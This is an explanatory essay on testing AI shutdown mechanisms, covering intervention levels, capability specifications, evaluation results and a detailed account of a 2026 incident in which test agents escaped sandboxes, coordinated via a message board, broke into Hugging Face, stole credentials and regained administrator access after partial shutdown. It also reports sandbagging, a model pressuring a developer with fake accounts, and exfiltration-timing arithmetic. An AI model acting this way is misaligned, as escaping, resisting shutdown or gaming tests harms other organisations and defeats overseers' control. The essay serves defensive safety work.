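# Testing emergency shutdown mechanisms for AI against the capabilities they must stop

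## What a last-resort shutdown mechanism is

A last-resort shutdown mechanism is a technical means of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system that its operators hold in reserve in case other safeguards fail. Newspapers and legislators mostly call it a kill switch, while the industrial term is "emergency shutdown". *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as a way to quickly shut down whatever processes an organisation believes are contributing to an ongoing harmful event (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). Such equipment is standard in refineries and chemical plants, but AI companies are still working out what theirs should look like.

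Part of the difficulty is that an AI system consists of several things. A model is a large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. Its output is usually text, which has no effect beyond the screen unless ordinary software acts on it. When that software gives a model tools (a browser, a command line, an email account) and lets it work through many steps, the result is an agent. Perez (2026) emphasizes this division of labour in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. There are therefore at least two things to stop, the model and the software that acts on its output, and they ordinarily run on servers that belong to different firms.

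People usually think of these mechanisms as a way to stop rogue AI, meaning a system that operates outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. Stopping a customer who misuses a well-behaved model is much easier, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that the two kinds of incident need different shutdown mechanisms.

### Detect, decide, execute, verify

A shutdown takes four steps. Someone, or monitoring software, has to detect that a system is doing harm; a person with the authority has to decide to stop it; a person with access has to execute the stop; and somebody has to verify that the system has stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar chain with an extra step for understanding the problem. It adds that the order can change, since an automatic limit may take effect at a warning sign before anyone understands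 what is wrong.

A shutdown mechanism depends on the problem being detected first, and detection can be unreliable. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring in ten trials. Half of the attacks got through every time, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use, but they do show that detecting the need for a shutdown can depend on luck. Even when an intrusion is detected, its source may be unknown. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

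People may fail to trigger a shutdown even when nothing technical prevents it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before an employee halted the escalator, and the man died ten days later. OpenAI has tried to deal with hesitation by making a pause the default. Under the procedure that Axios describes, monitoring software alerts staff, who must pause the agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For severe cases, the company wants shutdown to become fully automatic. Thirty minutes is fast for a human decision, but whether it is fast enough depends on what the agent can do in that time.

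According to Feldgoise and colleagues, a person ordering an emergency shutdown would have to know where the incident originates, which step would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that step and how to contact them.

Thinking of a shutdown mechanism as a button leaves out verification. An operator who shuts down a program and sees it vanish has evidence about that program only. Other copies may be running, and the agent may have left scheduled tasks behind. A decisive intervention leaves the system no running copy and no means of acting afterwards. A partial intervention, such as slowing the system or stopping some of its copies, leaves it able to act, and the two can look alike to the operator. A proposed law, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the company to confirm a shutdown and the government to then check it by audit, telemetry or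 on-site inspection. Even a decisive intervention does not undo messages already sent or payments already cleared, and someone still has to repair any altered records.

### Where a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possible stops by level, from the physical infrastructure that a model runs on up to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has what they call an intervention owner, the party with technical control over the switch, who need not be the system's developer. Perez goes through a similar set of sites. So do Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper that arranges the options as a ladder with the electricity grid on the last rung. Taken together, and running from the narrowest stop to the bluntest, the picture is roughly this:

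| Where the stop acts | What it does | Who controls it | What else stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Suspends a user or agent and revokes its passwords and keys | The model's provider, or the firm that deployed the agent | Very little | Anything using credentials that nobody knows about |
| Serving software | Stops the model answering requests | The model's provider | Every customer's use of that model | The agent's own program, with instructions already issued; copies on other people's machines |
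| Network | Blocks one address, or cuts many connections | Cloud firms, data centre operators, internet carriers | Anything from one connection to every service behind the link | Traffic on any path the stop missed |
| Chip | Disconnects a processor, or withholds permission for it to run | The data centre operator; in some proposals the chip maker or a regulator | Other work on the same chips | Copies on other chips |
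| Data centre power | Cuts the electricity | The data centre operator, then the utility or grid operator | Everything in the building | The site itself, if it has backup power |

Companies already sell shutdown products that work at the account level. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft says the shutdown order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can only be true of credentials the operator knows about, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used credentials without their operators' knowledge.

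Withdrawing a model altogether is far blunter. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them and it could not sort its users by nationality. The withdrawal did bar foreign nationals, but it also cut off a great many people the order did not cover.

Cutting off network access is a different problem, because it can fail if any path stays open. A data centre operator can cut its own connection. If the operator will not or cannot act, outsiders have to contact many private carriers and exchanges, each of which controls only part of the route.

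Chip-level stops are mostly proposals, apart from the crude option of unplugging the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among possible data centre controls, along with limits on the links between chips. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, in Scientific American, reports a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, that each chip should need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. The idea predates AI. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, told drivers who had run over a warning detonator to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The advantage of Nitzberg's scheme is that chips would stop if a communication link broke or an official was slow to act. The drawback is that a signalling fault would also halt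 harmless work.

Cutting the power to a data centre may not stop an AI system running there. Colgan and colleagues call it the least precise and costliest option, and they cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards. However, as one moves down the levels, the operator needs to know less about the system but disrupts more of its neighbours. An operator who cuts the power needs to know which building the system is in, but not which accounts it holds or what it is trying to do, and the building's other users lose power too.

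### Stops that need the system's compliance

An operator can also tell an agent to stop. This is easy and precise, and it lets the agent finish tidily, but it works only if the agent complies. The model receives the instruction as text, along with everything else it is processing. Perez argues that even a firmly worded instruction is one more consideration for the model to weigh. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing this kind of stop, inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work to see whether the agent halts.

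An agent can also be too willing to shut down. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A good instruction-based stop therefore needs a way for the agent to check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* includes such a check in its tests, partly so that an agent's doubt about the sender is not mistaken for unwillingness to stop.

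Cutting the power to an AI system does not require its compliance. In principle, neither does revoking a credential or closing an account, because conventional software enforces those steps whatever the model produces. Hardware and software controls can therefore both work without the system's compliance, provided it cannot get at them. If an agent has full administrative rights on the machine running a shutdown program, the program works only if the agent leaves it alone, which is much the same as needing its consent. Any action by an AI system that prevents, delays or undoes its own shutdown counts as resistance, whatever the cause. An agent with no wish to survive may do the same damage by removing an obstacle to its task. Perez concludes that a shutdown has to rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent.

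Even if a shutdown mechanism executes independently of the model, execution is only one of four steps. Cutting the power stops a machine regardless of what the model on it is computing, but somebody has to order the cut. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system might falsify the monitoring so that nobody concludes anything is wrong, or might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise act.

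### Why an industrial emergency stop is a poor guide

A refinery's emergency shutdown system consists of sensors, control logic and valves. When a pressure or temperature crosses a threshold, the valves bring the plant to a safe state, and they are often designed to do the same if power or signal is lost. An abrupt halt can itself set off a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so engineers have to design the shutdown sequence in advance. But the plant cannot recognize that it is being shut down and act to prevent it. The only resistance is physical, such as the momentum of a braking train, as Perez observes, or the thermodynamics of a chemical reaction.

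In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that had been built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The attackers in that case were people outside the plant, but a sufficiently capable AI system may itself work against the operator's attempt to stop it. Such a system could notice signs of a coming shutdown, plan around it and act before it completes. It might also survive elsewhere through exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of its weights to computers its operator does not control) or self-replication (starting working copies of itself on other machines). Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

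A shutdown test result therefore needs a capability level attached to it, meaning a description of what the system can do, measured on tasks that matter for escaping or surviving a shutdown. Suppose an operator tests a power cut on a chatbot that has no tools, and the chatbot shuts down. The operator has learned that the switch connects to the right machines and that the staff know where it is. That is useful, but it is almost no evidence that the switch would stop an agent that can read the staff's messages and rent its own servers, even if the cable and the building are identical. A refinery's test result stays valid until something wears out or somebody changes the plant. An AI operator can install a more capable model behind the same switch in an afternoon, and the old result then no longer covers the system that is running.

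Present systems have resisted shutdown in controlled experiments, but Perez cautions that the scenarios are stylised and that nobody knows how often this happens in the real world. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that local interventions could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, and that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial". He thought a global cut-off would be almost impossible.

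### Objections to the picture of a switch

Several researchers think the "kill switch" metaphor itself does harm. Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research, in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), calls the idea of a single button misleading, since countless companies run AI services and nobody controls AI as a whole. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute finds it reductive for much the same reason. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and he considers these useless to a company that has not decided in advance how it will respond. Perez makes the strongest criticism, arguing that the phrase makes a question about institutions (who may stop what, and on whose evidence) look like one about engineering.

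This seems plainly right about "AI" in general, and no serious proposal depends on denying it, but it has less force against a particular mechanism for a particular system. Poibeau himself accepts that an operator can shut down a specific system when it controls the machines and services the system depends on. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, similarly says that an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and practice for a centralised system wholly under its operator's control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, describes an extreme case. If an AI system spread itself as a computer worm, defenders would have to interrupt every copy simultaneously, device by device.

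Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, raises a different objection. He argues that talk of kill switches feeds the misleading idea that the main danger is a machine with a will of its own, when the more concrete risk is people's growing dependence on these systems. The two concerns are more closely related than he suggests. Papernot told the news agency AFP, in a report that RTL Today carried, that as institutions and businesses build AI into more of their work, cutting the computing power will stop more legitimate functions too. An operator may therefore hesitate to shut down a system even when it isn't resisting.

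## Stating the capability level a shutdown must stop

An engineer cannot test a shutdown switch against "a dangerous AI", because the phrase does not specify what the system can do. Nuclear regulators had the same problem with "a terrorist attack", and they dealt with it by describing the attacker in a document called a design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* describes it as a statement of the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system has to protect against. The details are classified, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) reports that the document covers the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they could use.

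US rules have included such threats since 1979, and the NRC expects sites to defend against them "with high assurance". The NRC's *Threat Assessment* describes two, one for sabotage and one for the theft of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants states to assess the threat first, then describe the adversary in detail, and only then design the protection. The order matters because it is tempting to start with the protection and fit the threat to it. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the NRC for altering a draft threat after the industry objected, which gave the appearance that the Commission had considered what plants could feasibly resist rather than who might attack them. An AI company that writes the specification for its own shutdown mechanism faces a similar temptation to start from what the mechanism can stop rather than what the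 AI can do.

Separate specifications for sabotage and theft make sense for AI as well, because some shutdowns have to stop a system that is trying to keep running where it is, while others have to stop one that is trying to get its weights out. A power cut that takes an hour to arrange might pass a test against the first kind of system but be useless against the second. Keeping the specification secret is harder with AI, since an agent with access to company documents may be able to read the specification of the switch meant to stop it.

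### RAND's scale for attackers

The nearest equivalent in AI security is a scale for people trying to steal a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) defines five levels of attacker by "operational capacity". The lowest, OC1, is roughly one person with general security skills, several days and up to $1,000. OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and is meant to cover criminal syndicates and insiders. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with around 1,000 specialists, years to work and up to $1 billion. RAND pairs each level with defences that should hold against it, so a company can say which attacker it has prepared for.

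People, time and money are a reasonable scale for human attackers because human skills tend to come in familiar combinations. A team that can break into a well-defended network can usually also rent a server and talk its way past a receptionist. AI systems' skills are much more uneven. A model may find software flaws faster than most professionals but fail an identity check that any adult could pass. A single number would obscure this unevenness, which matters because some escapes depend on finding software flaws and others on passing identity checks. An AI agent working inside a company also starts with some of the access that RAND's outside attackers have to gain.

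### A profile instead of a number

A specification is more useful if it lists each capability separately, along with the mechanism that capability could defeat. The six capabilities below are based on the places where a stop can act and on the four steps of detecting, deciding, executing and verifying.

| Capability | What it can defeat | How a tester can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a coming shutdown | Any stop with a gap between the decision and the last step | Put signs of a shutdown in what the agent reads, and check whether its reasoning or actions change |
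| Finding and using software flaws | Account suspensions, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and shutdown programs on machines it can reach | Hacking exercises and simulated networks, graded by how long a human expert needs |
| Self-replication | Cutting the chips, power or network at one site | Separate tasks for copying weights, starting a copy and keeping it running |
| Obtaining money and computing power | Withdrawing the operator's own servers and payment accounts | Tasks such as renting a server or passing an identity check |
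| Persuading staff | Any stop that a person has to order or carry out | Role-play, or controlled trials with people |
| Coordinating with copies | Stopping copies one at a time | Tasks for many agents at once, with a check on what passes between them |

In a hypothetical example, the operator of a coding agent might require a shutdown to stop every copy of the system within five minutes of the order. The operator would specify that the system can run as up to 200 copies, read the staff's chat, exploit any flaw that a skilled professional would find in a week, and spend $5,000 on cloud servers. Writing down specific figures is useful because they can be proved wrong. A tester can give an agent or a hired team those abilities and see whether the shutdown works. If the next model can find flaws that take a professional a month, the operator knows which part of the specification is out of date.

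The profile describes only what a model can do. Researchers use separate experiments to study whether a model would use its abilities to avoid shutdown, and a last-resort mechanism should not depend on the model being unwilling to do so.

### What testers have measured

Self-replication has the most systematic tests. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. They divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, starting a copy on new hardware and keeping that copy running. They tested five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest variants alone. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out past simple security, but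 they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. The team concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

That verdict dates from early 2025. By December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks does not directly give the chance of a whole escape. Suppose an escape needs four stages and a model has a 60% chance at each. If the stages are independent, it gets through all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But the operator may be running many copies. If ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%. Real stages and real copies are not independent, and copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, which would lower the 75% figure. A success rate per attempt is still the wrong number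 to put in a specification, because a decisive intervention has to stop even the most successful copy.

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. In it, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes reasoned through how a future rogue system might earn money, buy computing power and hide from the authorities. They found no decisive barrier to its doing so on a large scale, but they tested no model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to measurement. It describes a pilot assessment, conducted with the companies' participation, of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concerns "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their operators' knowledge or permission. METR (2026) concluded in a progress report that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to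 start a minimal rogue deployment. Part of the evidence came from eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's infrastructure. On this evidence, a specification written for one of those companies should already include a small unauthorised deployment, though how long one would last is a separate question.

AISI's trends report found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. It also recorded the first model to complete a task that normally requires ten years' experience. Those figures are now well out of date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, as "nation-state-level". That phrase would put Mythos in the upper part of RAND's scale if taken literally, but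 it comes from campaigners against building superhuman AI and does not report a test against the definitions of OC4 or OC5.

Better evidence that models can break into real systems comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set which that search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that ship with released versions, so the cases are better evidence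 of what models are able to do, which is what matters when specifying a shutdown, than of what an ordinary customer's agent would do.

Persuasion is much harder to measure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an AISI test in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. One incident is not enough to estimate a success rate, and reviewing code differs from a duty manager's decision whether to shut down a data centre. But the incident shows that a model can target someone outside the test, and that a shutdown plan which depends on one employee's judgement needs some protection for that employee.

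The evidence on coordination and on noticing a shutdown is weaker. Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, drawing on an account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They write that groups of these agents coordinated to acquire resources and internet access and to "systematically investigate their own mortality". If that is right, agents were gathering information about their own shutdown without being told to. The account is second-hand and gives no rates, and "mortality" is an interpretation. An operator could reasonably include both capabilities in a specification based on this account, but would have little basis for choosing a level.

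### Why a measured level can be too low

A capability test records what a model did under particular conditions, and its true ability may be higher. Getting a model to do its best, called elicitation, takes well-designed tools, suitable instructions, enough computing time and many attempts. Outside testers rarely have all of these. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its assessment and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR calls the assessment preliminary. The assessment also concerned the model's ability to do AI research, which overlaps only partly with the profile above. A model could get much better at renting servers under a false name without scoring any higher on those research tests.

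Tests can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's capabilities. When METR (2026) gave the earlier Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR judged from other evidence that the model was roughly on the existing trend, and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research have also saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. By November, METR was reporting as a headline finding that the abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

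Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging directly threatens a capability specification because it makes the model seem less capable than it is. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. It noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and suspected that there was more.

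Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' better recognition of tests. Either would produce good test results, so it is hard to tell from those results which explanation is right. Only better training would be expected to improve behavior outside the test, where the shutdown mechanism would have to work.

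A measured capability level also applies to a model together with its tools. Someone who later gives the model a browser, a payment card, a longer memory or a hundred parallel copies changes the system without changing the weights, and may not realize that it needs a new test. Anthropic's four incidents are an unintended example. The testers' description of the system included no internet connection, but the system that ran had one. A shutdown plan based on that description would have covered only the test machines.

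### What a safety margin can do

Engineers usually allow for this kind of uncertainty with a margin, so that the mechanism can stop something more capable than anything yet measured. If capability grows steadily, the operator can estimate how large the margin should be. METR originally found that time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete) doubled every seven months, and it still cites that figure as its baseline. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 between annual tests of the shutdown mechanism. An operator whose agent can now do eight-hour tasks should therefore specify a shutdown that works against an agent capable of 26-hour tasks. If the operator suspects that better elicitation would have doubled the measured horizon, the figure becomes 52 hours.

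The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes an apparent acceleration in AI progress. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, the yearly factor would be nearly 11, and the same eight-hour agent would need a specification of about 86 hours, before any allowance for elicitation. Retesting more often is one way to reduce the margin. With a seven-month doubling time, testing every three months requires a factor of only about 1.35.

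A margin of this sort has to start from a finite measurement, which the Mythos 5 tests did not produce. Using one also means assuming that the next model will be better at the same things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of the dangers from its own models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Multiplying a hacking score, by however much, does not account for an agent that has learned to persuade an engineer not to press the shutdown button. If a model is sandbagging, the size of the error depends on what it hides. Cotra goes further, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months.

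When an operator can't measure a capability, it can still assume the worst and work out what precautions that would require. Assuming that the agent reads every staff message adds little work, since staff only have to arrange a shutdown over some other channel. Assuming that it can persuade any employee is more demanding, because then no single person can hold the power to cancel a shutdown. Assuming that it already has copies on unknown computers worldwide would defeat every mechanism the operator controls. This last assumption doesn't help the operator design the switch, but it marks the capability level beyond which the operator's own switch is the wrong tool.

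### Letting the capability trigger the stop

Many governance proposals instead use capability levels as thresholds that require some action when a model reaches them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives autonomous replication as an example of a level that could trigger a halt in development. It rates setting capability thresholds as only moderately ready for use and needing significant further effort, but reports no technical hurdle to limiting the computing power used in training. This fits the measurement record, since counting chips is easier than finding out what a model can do.

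Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, raises a deeper objection to such thresholds. If a system wants to preserve itself, it may already be able to prevent the shutdown by the time anyone has established that it is dangerously capable. His unorthodox suggestion is to give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The designers would place it in a deliberately weak inner sandbox, inside a strong outer one, with an off switch between the two. They would make the switch easy to reach with any ability that worries them. For instance, if they fear unrestricted web access, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. A system too weak to reach the switch would do its useful work instead.

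This builds a margin into the mechanism, because reaching the switch has to be easier than doing the harm. If the worry is that the system will manipulate people, the puzzles that open the inner sandbox must require less insight into human minds than real manipulation does. The idea is so far a thought experiment, and Conitzer acknowledges that designers might overlook a dangerous ability or make the switch too hard to reach, and that training might not produce the intended goal. He also worries that people whose system kept switching itself off would strengthen the inner sandbox until the system did some work, gradually using up the margin through changes that each looked like a repair.

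### When low risk rests on limited ability

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report are the clearest example of how much currently depends on capability levels. The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and only then addresses whether they are misaligned and whether safeguards would catch them. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

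Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and rested entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review,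 but it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on what the models could not yet do when it agreed that risk was very low. The margin has since narrowed. A companion piece from November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

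This kind of finding no longer applies once the operator installs a more capable model. Testers then have to measure the new model with tests that are already becoming too easy for current models.

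## Speed and reach on computers the operator controls

A shutdown is a race, even on computers that belong to the operator. The system needs a certain time to put itself, or the effects of its actions, where the operator can no longer undo them. The operator needs time for each of the four steps, and the shutdown succeeds only if

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(execute) + T(verify) < T(out of reach)

Both sides of the inequality are measured from when the system begins to do harm, which may be long before anyone knows about it. Verification time is included because an operator who finds a surviving copy has to start again with less time left. The operator should plan with pessimistic figures, such as how long the steps take on a Sunday night. A more capable system changes both sides, since it gets out of reach sooner and may take longer to detect.

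### How long the weights take to leave

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time in which an agent could copy them out:

| Outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte | Share copied during a 30-minute human check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | All of it, with 17 minutes to spare |
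| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 22.5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | About 0.2% |

If copying starts at the moment of the alert, a 30-minute check is too slow on the fastest connection but fast enough on the other two. The break-even speed, at which the copy and the check finish at the same time, is about 4.4 gigabits per second. If the alert arrives half an hour after copying starts, the break-even speed halves to 2.2 gigabits per second.

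An agent also has to find the weights, get permission to read them, and find a computer elsewhere that can run them, which gives the operator more time than these figures show. But the agent could shorten the transfer by sending different parts of the file over different connections, or by sending a compressed version of the model. A version a quarter of the size would take 33 minutes to send over the 1-gigabit connection, barely longer than the check.

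An agent can attack other people's computers while its model's weights stay on the operator's servers. A stolen password is a few dozen bytes and can be sent in well under a second over any connection in the table. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents copied a private dataset of 731 megabytes, which would take less than ten minutes even at 10 megabits per second. A limit on outgoing data that delays the weights' departure by nine days therefore does very little to protect other people's passwords.

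### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a service that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was responsible for most of what followed, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model for a smaller part.

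The trouble began two months earlier, during training in May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents replied to such notes, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time, but the people who later led the incident response didn't know about the board or understand what it meant.

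OpenAI then had two more warnings. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board. OpenAI says in its technical report that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity overloaded the package service on 4 July. After a second alert the next day, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), and they rebuilt the message board the same day.

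Many of these agents were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers and set out to steal them. They took over a customer's program running on another company's cloud and used it as an outside base. They also found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July, they used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems. Over the next two days, they downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal services.

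Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or roughly 80 every half-hour, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of them failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but an attacker that can try 80 actions during a half-hour human check doesn't need a high success rate. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman who wrote to OpenAI about the incident, says roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack.

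Hugging Face ended the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system that sorts security signals spotted it. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They lost some time because they first used commercial AI models to analyse the attack, and the models' safeguards, which could not tell a defender from an attacker, blocked the attackers' commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, and says the analysis then took hours instead of days.

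OpenAI's agents continued their activity inside OpenAI, working their way into its research network between 13 and 19 July. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security tool itself. By 15:59, they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, and connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

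Verification took much longer. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Agents running a different model had meanwhile used key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access, so stopping the earlier agents would not have been enough. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the first runs stopped, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

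OpenAI detected the agents' activity too late to protect Hugging Face. Its alert on 19 July came six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered, so even an instant shutdown could not have helped by then. On OpenAI's own network, the agents would not have read the 956 secrets if staff had paused every run within 30 minutes of that alert. The alert of 27 June is more worrying in a way, because the monitoring worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but staff let the test continue.

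The agents were acting on other companies' machines, but the model that chose their actions was running on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could stop every agent from making new decisions by stopping the model there. Programs already running elsewhere might continue, and anything the agents had published would remain. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website over several weeks.

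### OpenAI's revised procedure

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, responders have to find a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they had to find a reason to stop it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags concerning activity. The 30 minutes for dismissing the alert come after that, so an agent may have an hour before staff start to pause it. In that time, a 1-gigabit connection can carry 45% of the example model's weights, and a 10-gigabit connection could carry the whole file four times.

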